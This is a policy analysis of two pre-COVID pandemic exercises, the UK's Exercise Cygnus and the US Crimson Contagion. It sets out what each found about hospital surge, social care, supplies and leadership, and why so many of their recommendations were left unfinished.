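# Exercise Cygnus and Crimson Contagion: what two government pandemic exercises found before COVID-19, and why little was done

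## Exercise Cygnus: what it tested and what it found

In October 2016, the UK government ran Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a severe influenza pandemic. In 2019, the US government ran a series of similar rehearsals called Crimson Contagion. Officials in both countries identified long lists of weaknesses, many of which remained when COVID-19 arrived in early 2020. Journalists, auditors and a public inquiry have since re-examined the two exercises, asking why so little changed and whether further changes would have made much difference.

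Governments rehearse emergencies because a plan for a rare disaster otherwise goes untested until the disaster comes. The UK government's *Why exercise your disaster response* includes among its reasons finding an organisation's weak spots and training the people who would have to respond. After an exercise, somebody writes an after-action report on what happened and what should change. Each weakness in the report counts as a "lesson identified", and it becomes a lesson learned only when something has changed because of it. Most of the later argument about Cygnus depends on this distinction.

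Cygnus was a command post exercise, one of the four types listed in Ready Scotland's *Preparing Scotland Exercise Guidance* (2022), alongside discussion, tabletop and live exercises. In a command post exercise, officials work from their usual posts and run the response by meetings, telephone and email, without deploying people or equipment in the field. A live exercise does deploy them. In a tabletop exercise, the Cabinet Office notes, participants talk through a scenario, usually over hours rather than days. Americans also use the term "functional exercise" for a rehearsal that tests coordination and decisions in real time without deploying anyone.

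Two British institutions come up often below. COBR, short for Cabinet Office Briefing Room, refers to the government's central crisis meetings of ministers or officials. A local resilience forum is a partnership of councils, emergency services, health bodies and others that plans for emergencies in one area of England or Wales. The UK government's *Planning for a Possible Influenza Pandemic* describes how, in an emergency, much the same people form a strategic coordinating group to run the local response.

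### Design and scenario

Planning for Cygnus began in 2014. That autumn, the government postponed the exercise because the people who would have run it were busy with the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, although Wales went ahead with its own part. Planning restarted in December 2015 with the original scenario. Public Health England, then the national health protection agency, ran the exercise for the Department of Health. It finished the main account, the *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020), in July 2017, but the government did not publish it until 2020.

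In August 2016, at the request of the Chief Medical Officer, the design team ran Exercise Cygnet, a one-day tabletop exercise in Westminster. Senior people from the health service, social care and the voluntary sector worked through week four of the same pandemic, first assuming it was moderate and then severe. Every organisation had a plan for both, but the plans lacked detail about how anyone would carry them out. For instance, participants asked Public Health England to clarify who would get protective equipment from the national stockpiles and which private and voluntary providers would have to find their own.

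Cygnus ran from 18 to 20 October. More than 950 people took part, from the Department of Health and 12 other government departments, the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish administrations, the National Health Service (NHS), Public Health England, eight local resilience forums and six prisons. The organisers built the exercise around four simulated COBR meetings. Officials met on the first evening, and ministers met the next morning, chaired by the Health Secretary. On the last day, officials met in the morning and ministers met in the afternoon, chaired by the Minister for the Cabinet Office. Between these meetings, participants held their own meetings, wrote situation reports and dealt with eight people playing journalists, who rang press offices and posted stories on a mock news site.

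The disease in the exercise was "swan flu", an H2N2 influenza virus that had emerged abroad in June. When the exercise began, the UK was in the seventh week of its response. Manufacturers had orders for a vaccine, but none was available. The health service was giving antiviral drugs to everyone with symptoms, and NHS England, which runs the health service in England, expected hospitals to fill within days. Because the exercise started so late in the outbreak, participants were managing the consequences of a pandemic already out of control. The UK government's *About Exercise Cygnus* (2020) confirms that the designers did not aim to find ways to prevent widespread transmission, a limit that critics have since emphasised.

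The exercise was easier than a real pandemic in several respects. Everyone knew the dates in advance, play stopped overnight, and the briefing documents already contained the scientific advice. Mark Lloyd, who led the Local Government Association, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that only 8 of the 42 local resilience forums took part. That figure slightly understates participation. The eight were all English, and according to the *Exercise Cygnus Wales De-Brief Report* (2016), groups from all four Welsh forums joined a workshop on 18 October. Still, most of the country's local planners were absent, so the exercise was not a good test of how a national department would cope with all the forums.

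### The death toll

Public Health England gives two different death tolls for the scenario, and neither matches the obvious sum. The attack rate, meaning the share of the population who fall ill, was 50%. The case fatality rate, the share of those ill who die, was 1.5%. In a country of about 65 million people that makes

0.50 × 0.015 × 65 million = 487,500,

or roughly 490,000 deaths. The report's opening summary has 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. Its later passage on managing the dead has about 450,000, for exactly the rates just used.

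A footnote to the 450,000 figure explains most of this. It leads to the guidance already mentioned, which the Home Office wrote for people planning to handle large numbers of bodies. The guidance has a table of deaths for different attack and fatality rates, and the entry for 50% and 1.5% is 450,000, which is right only for a population of 60 million. The guidance seems to date from around 2008, when 60 million was a reasonable round number. So whoever wrote the Cygnus passage probably took the figure from an old table, and the missing 40,000 deaths come from population growth and rounding.

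The lower range has no such footnote, but it probably comes from the briefing pack that participants received before the exercise, which gave an attack rate of 25 to 40% and the same 1.5% fatality rate. In a population of 65 million, those rates would produce about 244,000 to 390,000 deaths, which is close to the lower range. However, the summary gives that range for a pandemic affecting up to half the population, which doesn't match the briefing pack's attack rate.

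British planners had considered worse figures than these. Their reasonable worst-case scenario is the most severe version of a risk that they judge plausible enough to plan for. For influenza, it combined a 50% attack rate with a 2.5% fatality rate, or about 810,000 deaths in 2016. The Cygnus designers lowered the fatality rate to allow for antivirals.

The totals also hide how bunched the deaths would be. On the planning curve in the UK government guidance, 43% of them fall in the sixth and seventh weeks. Out of 450,000, that is more than 90,000 deaths a week, when the UK normally has 11,000 or 12,000. (The Cygnus wave apparently ran a little later than that curve, since the briefing pack still had the peak to come.)

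### The verdict and the 22 lessons

In its central finding, Public Health England judged that the country's command, control and emergency response structures were a sound basis for responding to pandemic influenza, a point that retellings often omit. It also judged that the plans, policies and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". People broadly knew which meetings to hold and who should attend, but they did not have enough beds, carers or mortuary space, and often had no agreed way of finding more.

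The main findings were four "key learning outcomes". The first was that the UK needed a pandemic concept of operations, a single overview of who does what and how the organisations fit together. The existing national strategy, from 2011, came with at least eight other documents, and some of the plans and organisations it referred to no longer existed. Some bodies had no written plan and relied on what staff remembered of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, but those staff were leaving.

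The second was that government should prepare "legislative easements", temporary relaxations of the law that ministers could bring in quickly to free up services. The third was that planners did not understand how the public would react to a pandemic on this scale. The fourth concerned surge capacity, the ability to expand beds, staff, supplies or services quickly when demand rises far above normal. Public Health England found it lacking in some key areas.

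The report's four key outcomes group 22 detailed lessons under broad headings. The report also arranges these lessons by the exercise's eight objectives. Ten come under the first objective, testing organisations' own plans, and the rest cover public messaging, decisions across government, scientific advice, social care, the voluntary sector, excess deaths and prisons. Early press reports of 26 recommendations added the four outcomes to the 22 lessons.

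The lessons are weakly worded. Three begin "Further work is required", several others recommend only that somebody consider or examine a problem, and none has a deadline. Such lessons are easy to accept, but it is hard to check later whether anyone has acted on them.

### Hospitals: surge and triage

On the first day of the exercise, the scenario required far more hospital care than the NHS could give, so participants considered the most drastic option in the health plans, population-based triage. This means rationing treatment by likely benefit across the whole population when normal care can no longer reach everyone. Doctors always make some choices of this kind, but under population-based triage a patient who would ordinarily get a ventilator, and might well survive on it, could be refused one because somebody else would probably benefit more.

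NHS England had brought draft proposals to Cygnus. Its confidential *Pandemic Influenza Briefing Paper* (2017), written eleven months later, describes what the step would involve. England had about 3,500 critical care beds with ventilators. Hospitals might double that to 7,000 by taking over operating theatres and recovery areas, but they could sustain that level for two weeks at most, according to a 2009 estimate, and nobody had ever tried it. The paper set the nominal trigger for starting to withdraw ventilation at close to 6,500 occupied beds, a figure that planners would adjust to the particular pandemic. Once demand exceeded the surge capacity, hospitals would stop offering ventilation to new patients. If numbers kept rising, they might close critical care altogether and send its nurses to the wards, where each could look after many more people.

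NHS England estimated that ending critical care would lead to about 4,800 deaths a week. Stopping 14 other major hospital services, including treatment for strokes and heart attacks, would bring the total to 12,606 a week, or about 75,000 over a six-week peak. These deaths would be in addition to those from influenza. According to the paper, hospitals were not expected to stop all of those treatments, so the total illustrates an extreme case and is not a forecast. Ministers would decide only whether population-based triage could begin, and clinicians would make the decisions about patients.

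In Lesson 5, Public Health England called for more work on nearly every part of this. It listed several unsettled questions: what would trigger the change, who would decide on it, how the four nations would act together, what the alternatives were, and whether the medical profession, which would have to apply the rationing, would accept it. In Lesson 6, on the rest of hospital surge, it called for modelling of the lives saved and lost by closing each service, plans to move staff to the worst-hit areas, and a rapid discharge protocol so that staff could decide quickly who stayed in hospital and who left.

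### Social care

The NHS proposed to free hospital beds through reverse triage, which means discharging the patients who can most safely leave. These patients would often go into social care, either in care homes or in their own homes with nursing or other help. The hospitals' surge capacity therefore depended on spare capacity in social care, which was already under heavy pressure in normal times. Local responders at Cygnus doubted that social care could provide what the plan assumed.

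They could not test the assumption either, because nobody could count the social care places. The eight forums tried out a special situation report on social care designed by the Department of Health, but it was unclear whether that department or the Department for Communities and Local Government was responsible for the answers. A bigger difficulty was that private providers held much of the capacity, and the forums told Public Health England that they could not assess it accurately. People who arranged their own care from independent providers were particularly hard to trace, as were those who depended on relatives who might fall ill. One participant described collecting the information as "a massive amount of work" and thought that some of it might be impossible. Lesson 18 accordingly asked for a method of assessing social care capacity, without which a hospital emptying its wards would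 have to guess how many people there was room for elsewhere.

Lesson 19 was about finding more places to care for people. Participants in both Cygnet and Cygnus had discussed using hotels and military premises. Public Health England suggested contracts with large hotel chains, reopening closed facilities and buying extra places from the 50 biggest care home companies, which could sign contingency contracts more easily than a small home. It also proposed ring-fenced emergency money, possibly paid to the NHS so it could buy the places itself.

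Staffing a hotel full of frail patients would be harder than finding the building, because carers would be falling ill along with everyone else. The report mentions absence rates of 20 to 40% in the sector. It proposes redeploying staff and bringing back recently retired nurses and care workers, but does not estimate how many would come or how many beds any of these measures would yield. Its social care lessons address shortages of places and staff, but not how to keep infection out of the care homes that would take in hospital patients.

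In Lesson 20, Public Health England said that planners should challenge the assumption, made by some participants, that the voluntary sector would fill the gap. Cygnet had already shown that no national mechanism existed for directing voluntary organisations, most of which work locally. At Cygnus the subject was optional for the forums, which learned little about it. According to the same passage, social care received little attention in the COBR meetings or in the discussions that fed into them. Ministers therefore spent the exercise on a hospital crisis without looking closely at the service that was supposed to relieve it. The doubts about social care are among the best-supported findings, because they came up at both exercises and came from the local responders who would have had to make the plan work.

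### Deaths, absence and public messages

The scenario also produced more bodies than local services could handle, and the forums turned to national government for guidance that did not yet exist in enough detail. Part of the reason was that in 2010 ministers had allowed local responders to plan for fewer deaths than the national assumptions implied. The UK government guidance on managing deaths notes that 85% of mortuary space belongs to the NHS and that most councils have little in-house knowledge of the subject. At Cygnus the coordinating groups relied on a few specialists, and some health staff served more than one group at once, an arrangement that only just worked with eight forums. Lesson 21 recommended that seven departments review the whole capability for managing deaths, including the ethical questions about mass burial and body storage that local responders did not want to settle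 alone.

Organisations planned for different levels of staff absence. The exercise's organisers told them to assume that 30 to 35% of staff would be away at any one time, but NHS representatives thought absence could reach 40% once parents and carers stayed at home, and the Department for Work and Pensions used 50%. Local groups also worked from at least three sets of figures about the epidemic, all derived from the same data. Their reports to Whitehall ranged from everything being under control to near catastrophe, and the department receiving them struggled to build a coherent picture.

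Public messaging went worse nationally than locally. NHS England announced that it was suspending all planned surgery, while Public Health England repeated its standard hygiene advice and a regional office posted that the UK was "well prepared for Swan Flu". Nobody had prepared a communications strategy for population-based triage, the most alarming decision of the three days. When Public Health England later showed some of the exercise's news stories to a small focus group, its members thought the mixed messages would lead some people to believe the authorities were hiding the truth. The agency ran the group as a pilot and warned against treating it as representative, but this was one of the few times anyone asked members of the public about the response.

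## Crimson Contagion: what it found, and how little time was left to act

Less than three years after Cygnus, American officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic on a larger scale. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran the Crimson Contagion series between January and August 2019. The main account is its *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020). The designers were mostly interested in how the response would be organised. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, leads the federal response to a hurricane or an earthquake, but federal plans gave the lead in a pandemic to HHS, which does not normally direct other departments. The 2009 influenza pandemic and the Ebola and Zika outbreaks had convinced HHS that the country needed to prepare better for emergencies that FEMA did not lead.

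### Four events in eight months

The series began with a tabletop exercise on 23 and 24 January, in which HHS staff worked through the department's pandemic plans. On 10 April, officials from Chicago, Illinois and the federal government held another tabletop to see how their plans fitted together. At a seminar on 14 and 15 May, the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, met federal departments and the states due to take part in the summer exercise. They discussed how the federal government would organise itself and what help it could offer.

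The functional exercise ran from 13 to 16 August. It involved 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 74 local health departments and regional coalitions, 15 tribal nations and pueblos, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private-sector partners. Each of HHS's ten regions supplied at least one state, and a team in Washington played the states and agencies that were absent. The federal theme was coordination and public messages on Tuesday, information-sharing on Wednesday, finance on Thursday, and keeping government offices running on Friday.

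### The scenario and its toll

In the scenario, tourists in China caught a new strain of H7N9, an avian influenza virus, and carried it home on flights from Lhasa. The first American case appeared in Chicago. The exercise began at a point 47 days later in the scenario, with cases rising fast. The government's stockpiled H7N9 vaccine did not match the new strain, but it could serve as a first, priming dose until manufacturers produced a matching vaccine.

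Forecasts in the scenario gave a 90% chance of a very severe pandemic, with 110 million Americans ill, 7.7 million in hospital and 586,000 dead. The implied rates are

7.7 million ÷ 110 million = 7% of the sick in hospital,

586,000 ÷ 110 million = 0.53% of the sick dead.

In the Crimson Contagion scenario, about 34% of Americans would fall ill, based on the population of 321 million used for the federal vaccine priorities. In the Cygnus scenario, 50% of the British population would fall ill, and 1.5% of those would die. The British virus was nearly three times as deadly to those who caught it, and it would have killed about 0.75% of the population, compared with 0.18% in the American scenario. At the British rates, about 2.4 million Americans would have died.

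Like Cygnus, the exercise skipped the first weeks of the outbreak, so it didn't test bringing Americans home. HHS had never rehearsed this for a pandemic, according to *Biodefense* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. When the first flight from Wuhan landed in 2020, HHS's agencies were unsure which of them was in charge.

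### Who was in charge?

HHS sorted its findings into seven areas: legal authorities, funding, planning, coordination, situational assessment (how officials find out what is happening), resources and public information. In most of them, it found uncertainty about who was in charge.

Two directives conflicted over who was in charge. A 2016 presidential directive allowed a department such as HHS to lead the response to an unusual threat, but gave it no way to assign work to other departments or pay them for it. A 2003 directive still put the Secretary of Homeland Security in charge of coordinating federal operations. At a virtual meeting the National Security Council held on the third day, participants did not know whether their instructions would come from FEMA or HHS.

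The Stafford Act, the law that normally governs federal disaster funding, added to the doubt. Its definition of a major disaster does not mention pandemics, and the only earlier declarations to control a disease were for West Nile virus in New York and New Jersey in 2000. HHS thought a nationwide emergency declaration was unlikely. But President Trump made one on 13 March 2020, according to *Historically Unprepared* (2022), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee.

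The federal plans did not make clear who would lead the response. Before the exercise, some officials thought the plans put HHS in sole charge, while others thought that HHS led on health and FEMA handled the wider consequences. In the August exercise, participants divided the work between the two and soon had problems. Several states wanted to copy the federal structure but could not, because nobody had told them what it was.

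Planning for overloaded hospitals was just as uneven. Some states had fairly mature plans for "crisis standards of care", the nearest American equivalent of population-based triage, and others had none. On the first day, HHS's New England office asked, on behalf of its states, how to put such standards into practice. The question went to a group of senior HHS leaders, and nobody had answered it when the exercise ended.

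Many more questions went unanswered, which hurt coordination. Several states got no reply to requests for information in four days, even after the exercise's controllers stepped in. FEMA often asked HHS what help it should arrange and heard nothing back before the exercise ended. Officials had also renamed and restructured the usual conference calls, and the schedules they sent out gave little indication of who should join each one. HHS says some of this confusion was artificial, since the details of the calls would probably have been clear by the 47th day of a real pandemic, but that the same confusion would probably have arisen at the start.

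### Money and supplies

HHS had little money it could spend immediately. Participants put the cost of manufacturing vaccine alone at $6.2 billion, and extra funds requested from Congress could take two months or more to arrive. Meanwhile, other countries would be buying the same masks and drugs. HHS recommended that Congress and the White House budget office consider a $10 billion contingency fund.

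States had a smaller version of the same problem. Illinois and Chicago asked to spend their existing preparedness grants on the response. HHS and its public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), verbally agreed to relax the rules for 30 days but never put this in writing, so Illinois and Chicago could not spend the money. Colorado asked CDC a similar question and never got an answer.

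The clearest practical failure was in handling states' requests for supplies. With no standard form, states described what they needed in short essays that federal staff struggled to interpret. Often nobody confirmed that a request had arrived, so states sent it again, and federal staff had to sort through duplicates and different versions. CDC controlled the stockpiled vaccine, one HHS office ran the Strategic National Stockpile of medical supplies, and another handled everything else, each with its own tracking system, and states did not know which to ask.

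One state expected a sharp rise in cases and requested its full allocation of ventilators and vaccine. HHS made its own assessment of conditions there and refused. The state had thought that the supplies were already set aside for it and that its own assessment would decide the matter. Only three of the 12 states reported confusion about the stockpiles during the exercise, but nearly all 12 confirmed it at a meeting afterwards.

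Even with better paperwork, the US could not have made enough protective equipment, needles and syringes for a severe pandemic, and HHS expected other countries to keep their stocks for their own people. Participants never established whether the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on directing private industry for national defence, would let the government make manufacturers produce more.

### Information and public messages

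HHS and FEMA used different software to manage information, and the two systems could not exchange data. When a request reached HHS's desk in FEMA's coordination centre, staff typed it into the HHS system, watched for an answer and typed it into FEMA's.

Officials had agreed at an earlier exercise, and again at the May seminar, that HHS would write a single briefing for the National Security Council. HHS sent one on the first day, but on the second day FEMA sent its own, in its usual format and with some different information. Senior officials were unsure which to use.

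Participants found much of CDC's public guidance useful, but had trouble with its recommendation to delay the start of the school year by six weeks. In many places local districts make that decision, so some schools opened while others stayed shut. Chicago's health department roughly estimated that closures would cost $40 million a week. States worried about children who relied on school for hot meals, and were less willing to follow CDC's advice until they knew that federal emergency money was coming under the Stafford Act.

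HHS attached recommendations to nearly every finding, but many are as weakly worded as the Cygnus lessons, and none has a deadline.

### Four and a half months

The exercise ended on 16 August 2019, and a draft report followed in October. Robert Kadlec, the assistant secretary who directed the exercise, dated his foreword 9 December, and the final report is dated January 2020. CDC learned of the outbreak in China on 30 December, and the US confirmed its first case on 21 January. Officials therefore had four and a half months to act between the exercise and the first news of the virus, and only three weeks after the date of Kadlec's foreword.

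The charge that officials ignored warnings goes back to March 2020, when *The New York Times* reported on the October draft and presented the exercise as one of several such warnings. The White House said it had responded to the exercise with an executive order on influenza vaccines.

President Trump signed such an order in September 2019. In its after-action report, HHS cites the order as an instruction to estimate the cost of expanding domestic vaccine production. This was a sensible start on one of the problems the exercise found, although the order was probably already in preparation, since it was signed so soon afterwards. It did not address the confusion over leadership, the states' requests for supplies or the shortage of masks.

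HHS and FEMA officials told GAO that COVID-19 arrived before they could act on the findings. This explanation is convincing for the largest findings, because nobody could have rewritten the Stafford Act, obtained $10 billion from Congress and built factories for protective equipment between August and December.

Other recommendations were much smaller. HHS suggested that its stockpile office adopt the request form FEMA already used, that the two agencies publish a clear timetable of calls, and that states have written guidance on spending their grants. These changes needed no new law and little money. Officials also did not have to wait for the final report to learn of the problems, because players and evaluators had held debriefings straight after the exercise. The lack of time therefore excuses most of the inaction, but probably not all of it.

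### Findings that had come up before

Officials already largely knew about the problems, so the shortage of time matters less. GAO identified 74 exercises on biological threats between 2009 and 2019 that involved more than one federal department or agency. It analysed 19 after-action reports, 11 from exercises and eight from real outbreaks, and found 155 weaknesses that affected at least two departments. Of these, 128 concerned coordinating the response, managing information, or planning and exercising.

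After a 2010 exercise about an anthrax attack, the Department of Homeland Security noted that state and local governments needed to know what information each federal agency would want from them. Nine years later, in Crimson Contagion, federal officials asked some states for a live count of ventilators in use. The states did not track this and had not known anyone would ask.

GAO's proportions may not hold for all 74 exercises, because its staff chose the 19 reports by judgement. The sample also includes the Crimson Contagion report. GAO staff did not check whether agencies had since corrected particular weaknesses. A recurring finding may reflect a problem that everybody neglected, or a hard one that earlier fixes only partly solved.

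The Senate committee gives better evidence of neglect. Its staff counted more than ten unimplemented recommendations on preparedness, made since 2007 by GAO and HHS's inspector general and in HHS's own after-action reports. Three of GAO's had been open for over a decade. They called for clear roles for HHS and Homeland Security, better coordination with state and local governments, and information systems that could exchange data. All three problems had come up again in August 2019.

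The shortage of masks was also already known. The government never replaced the protective equipment it took from the national stockpile during the 2009 pandemic. In January 2020 the stockpile held 12.5 million N95 respirators (close-fitting masks that filter the air), many of them expired. CDC had estimated years earlier that health workers would need at least 1.7 billion in a pandemic, so the stockpile held less than 1% of what they would need.

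The committee's staff blamed this on a lack of money. Congress had added nothing to the Public Health Emergency Fund since 1999, and annual funding for the main hospital preparedness programme had fallen by nearly half since 2003. The staff worked for Democrats, and their account of early 2020 is harsh on the Trump administration, but these failures occurred under governments of both parties. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Biodefense in Crisis* (2021) similarly complains that the government had not acted, or had acted only in part, on most of the commission's recommendations before COVID-19.

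### Nobody's job to follow up

Officials also failed to fix even problems that needed little money. GAO's explanation is that nobody was responsible for following up findings across departments. Each agency's head was responsible for that agency's corrections, but no mechanism ensured that agencies made them. FEMA reviewed the reports submitted to its national exercise programme, which covered only some exercises, and HHS had no process for combining the results. GAO obtained after-action reports or other documents for only 42 of the 74 exercises. For the rest, agencies variously said that they had not written a report, could not find one or had no authority to release it.

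An arrangement like this can work when one department can fix the problem alone. But the main problem in Crimson Contagion was that HHS could not direct other departments, and it could not fix that without FEMA, the White House and Congress.

In 2018, the White House set up a Biodefense Steering Committee that might have taken this on. The health secretary chaired the committee, which was made up of department heads, and a coordination team of officials supported it. The team started with budget priorities and had not yet turned to exercises when the pandemic began.

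Officials also told GAO that before 2020 they had struggled to interest anyone in large biological exercises. Some local governments thought rehearsing was a waste of time because they believed such an event would never happen. Priorities changed with each new administration, and findings got lost in the transitions.

Some officials at Homeland Security saw the record more favourably. They said that each exercise tended to address the gaps exposed by the one before, and that preparedness had improved steadily as a result. There is some support for this, because the 2017 federal plan for biological incidents drew on lessons from swine flu, Ebola and Zika. But Crimson Contagion tested that plan, and HHS found that it did not adequately explain how the government would organise itself with HHS in the lead.

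In August 2021, GAO made the same four recommendations to Homeland Security, Defense, HHS and Agriculture. It asked them to work through the steering committee to define the capabilities that a major biological emergency requires, set priorities for exercising them, and report on them consistently. It also asked them to monitor the results of exercises and real emergencies, look for root causes, and name the agencies responsible for fixing them.

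By January 2026, GAO had closed all 16 recommendations as "no longer valid", without finding that anyone had carried them out. It closed them because the four departments lacked the authority to do what it had asked. Under the 2022 National Biodefense Strategy, the White House now led the work, the steering committee and its coordination team no longer existed, and nobody had inherited their responsibilities.

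## Why the British recommendations were left unfinished

Nobody in the United States was responsible for following up what the exercises found, but the British government set up a board of senior officials to do this five months after Cygnus, with a work plan and a deadline. Even so, 14 of the 22 lessons were still incomplete when officials reviewed progress in June 2020.

### From the ministers' meeting to the board's last meeting

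On 21 February 2017, Prime Minister Theresa May chaired a meeting about pandemic influenza. It was the first meeting in more than three years of the National Security Council's ministerial committee on threats and hazards. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, gave the presentation. According to the National Security Council's minutes, *Preparedness for High Priority Risks to UK Resilience* (2017), she told ministers that Cygnus had found "shortcomings in response planning" and that a severe pandemic might overwhelm health and social care by its fifth week.

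Hallett (2024), in *Module 1*, the first report of the public inquiry she chairs, complains that nobody at the meeting mentioned the main conclusion of Cygnus, that the country's plans and capability could not cope with a severe pandemic. This is a little harsh, because Public Health England did not finish its report until July, so ministers could not have read the final wording, and Hammond's slides gave them much of the substance. But the briefing prepared for Theresa May was gentler than the report. In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Hammond quotes its description of England as "reasonably well prepared for a mild to moderate strain" and notes its warning that a severe one would need more extreme measures. Jeremy Hunt, the Health Secretary, drew three lessons from Cygnus, about who should take decisions, the need for a draft bill and the handling of deaths. Neither his list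 nor the committee's recorded actions mentioned social care.

The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board first met on 29 March, with Hammond and a Department of Health official as joint chairs. It divided the work into five areas: health care; social and community care; excess deaths; staff absence in essential industries; and the bill, communications and ethical advice. Officials expected to finish everything by early 2018.

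Some of the work on the recommendations was delayed in the first summer. In *Pandemic Influenza Preparedness*, a note to the National Security Adviser that August, Hammond (2017) reported that most of the programme was on track, but that the Department of Health was reorganising and its legal, communications and policy teams were not giving it enough staff. The shortage was delaying work on social care and the bill, more than half of which was the department's responsibility.

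In early 2018, the Cabinet Office's *Update to the National Security Council (Threats, Hazards, Resilience and Contingencies)* moved the unfinished work to that summer and proposed a second year of tasks. Officials now planned to revise the 2011 pandemic strategy by February 2019. A separate Department of Health board was due to discuss in April, 18 months after the exercise, how to approach the Cygnus lessons that fell outside the ministers' programme. Also in April, Hunt and David Lidington, the Minister for the Cabinet Office, wrote to colleagues that there was more to do to bring preparedness to "an acceptable level".

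By November 2018, several first-year tasks were still unfinished. Officials blamed "resourcing pressures and EU Exit work" in the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board's *Work programme forward look* (2018). Britain was due to leave the European Union the following March, and Operation Yellowhammer, the government's planning for a no-deal exit, was taking up more and more staff. According to minutes published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), the chair reminded the board that prioritising some work should not mean downgrading the rest. The board then did not meet for a year. In January 2019, Hammond's unit told ministers that it was pausing most of its programmes but would continue work on the bill and excess deaths.

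Hallett writes that the ministers' committee never met again after February 2017, but the *Third Corporate Witness Statement of Roger Hargreaves* (Hargreaves, 2023), written for the Cabinet Office, says that it met repeatedly from July 2018 to discuss leaving the EU. Neither records another committee meeting on pandemic influenza. Boris Johnson dropped the committee when he became Prime Minister in July 2019. Hargreaves knows of no pandemic decision that this delayed, which is believable because most of the work had already stopped.

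The board met again on 27 November 2019. The Pandemic Flu Readiness Board's *Pandemic Influenza Readiness Board Work Stream Updates* (2019) gives the long illness of the NHS official leading the health care work as one reason for its slow progress. There was evidently little cover for that official, although the work was meant to prepare every hospital in England. The board planned a two-day exercise for spring 2020 to test what it had completed. It met once more, on 23 January 2020, and the exercise never took place.

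### The June 2020 table

In June 2020, officials recorded progress on each of the 22 lessons in a table that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry later published. They judged that the government had fully addressed eight lessons and partly addressed six, and that work on the other eight was continuing. Hallett counts the last two groups together as 14 incomplete lessons.

By Scotland's own count, 8 of the 22 recommendations were incomplete when the pandemic arrived, including fit-testing of protective equipment and expanding social care. The Scottish government had also paused work for Operation Yellowhammer, the planning for a no-deal Brexit. Scottish government official Gillian Russell said at a hearing covered by The Independent that the no-deal planning assumptions it received in October 2018 were "significantly challenging".

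The clearest success in the UK table was the draft Pandemic Influenza Bill, which became the starting point for the Coronavirus Act 2020. Officials had also set up a group to advise on ethics and written a standard against which local resilience forums could measure their pandemic plans. Work on excess deaths had made some progress. The new planning framework was still a draft in November 2019, but Hammond says it was the basis for the temporary mortuaries used in 2020.

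Social care was much further behind. Officials had written a policy paper on expanding it, and the directors who run councils' care services had received some advice on planning. But the government had paused work on guidance for the sector and on how the sector would report its capacity in a pandemic. No one had written the single overview of who does what, which the first of the four main findings had called for. Officials had left it until last because it was supposed to bring all the other plans together.

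The number 14 is approximate. Officials marked the two lessons on hospital surge and triage as complete because NHS England had written internal briefing papers, including the one that estimated the deaths from closing services. But NHS England was still writing the guidance that hospitals would use, so Hallett reasonably lists surge planning as unfinished. Officials also marked a lesson about regular meetings of the four nations' health ministers as complete, partly because those ministers were by then meeting about COVID-19. However, they listed the lesson on antiviral drugs as "ongoing" only because they keep those plans under permanent review. The table also includes work done during the pandemic's first months, so it probably makes preparations look more complete than they were in January 2020.

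### Whether "taken forward" meant done

The Department of Health, by then renamed the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC), gave the public a more favourable summary. Its *Annex A* (2020) said that the government had accepted every recommendation and that "actions on all 22 recommendations have been taken forward".

There is a decent case for this wording, because officials could point to some work under each of the 22 lessons, and the work on the bill was valuable. The lessons often required little more. If a lesson is that "further work is required" on triage, and NHS England then does more work on it, the government has arguably carried out the lesson.

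The statement accurately described the government's activity but was misleading about the results, because most readers would take it to mean that the government had fixed the problems. DHSC last updated the page in November 2020, five months after officials had counted 14 lessons as incomplete. In January 2020, hospital managers had no published guidance on population-based triage, even if unpublished papers existed in London.

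### Operation Yellowhammer

Ministers and officials gave the inquiry a different explanation, which was that staff had to move to Yellowhammer. May's government had told departments to put no-deal planning first, and the date for leaving the EU was fixed. According to ITV News' *Covid-19 Inquiry* (2023), Emma Reed, the DHSC director responsible for emergency preparedness, said she had weighed the "real and considerable threat" of no deal against the "risk of a threat" from a pandemic. The government's 2019 risk assessment put the chance of a catastrophic influenza-type pandemic within two years at between 1% and 5%.

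Yellowhammer also brought benefits. Hammond says that around 15,000 civil servants were trained in crisis management. Some of the extra staff who had joined her unit were still there when COVID-19 arrived, and began working on it immediately. The government understood supply chains better and had larger stocks of critical medicines, and it based its COVID-19 data dashboard on one designed for a no-deal exit. Oliver Dowden, a Cabinet Office minister at the time, told the inquiry that all this had made the country "match fit". (Hallett reports him as saying that the government had recruited 15,000 extra staff, but Hammond's more modest account, that it trained them, is more likely.) Hammond thinks Yellowhammer arguably helped the COVID-19 response on balance, but that finishing the pandemic programme would have left the country better prepared.

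The odds are less reassuring than Reed's phrase suggests. If one applies them to the 750,000 deaths that Hammond had presented to ministers in 2017, the expected toll is

0.01 × 750,000 = 7,500 deaths at the low end,

0.05 × 750,000 = 37,500 deaths at the high end.

The board's work could have prevented only some of these, but much of it was set aside for a year. Yellowhammer's benefits were also mostly in general crisis management. Trained civil servants could run a meeting or a data system, but they could not tell a hospital which patients to ventilate or find carers for discharged patients. Outside London, the operation took time from pandemic planning. A November 2019 briefing released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) records that local resilience forums had prioritised their no-deal plans and exercises.

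The work was already late before Yellowhammer. Hammond reported the shortage of staff in August 2017, and officials moved the deadlines in early 2018, before the large increase in no-deal planning that she described to the board in November 2018. Hallett concludes that the board would have missed its 2018 deadline even without Yellowhammer.

However, the work could have been late and still finished before COVID-19. The one-year programme had already slipped by about a year, to February 2019. Another six months' delay would have moved the end to August 2019, and another year's to February 2020, just too late. Yellowhammer did not cause the original delay, but it may well have prevented the work from being finished in time. The bill supports this view, because Hammond's unit protected it from the pause and the bill was ready to use in 2020.

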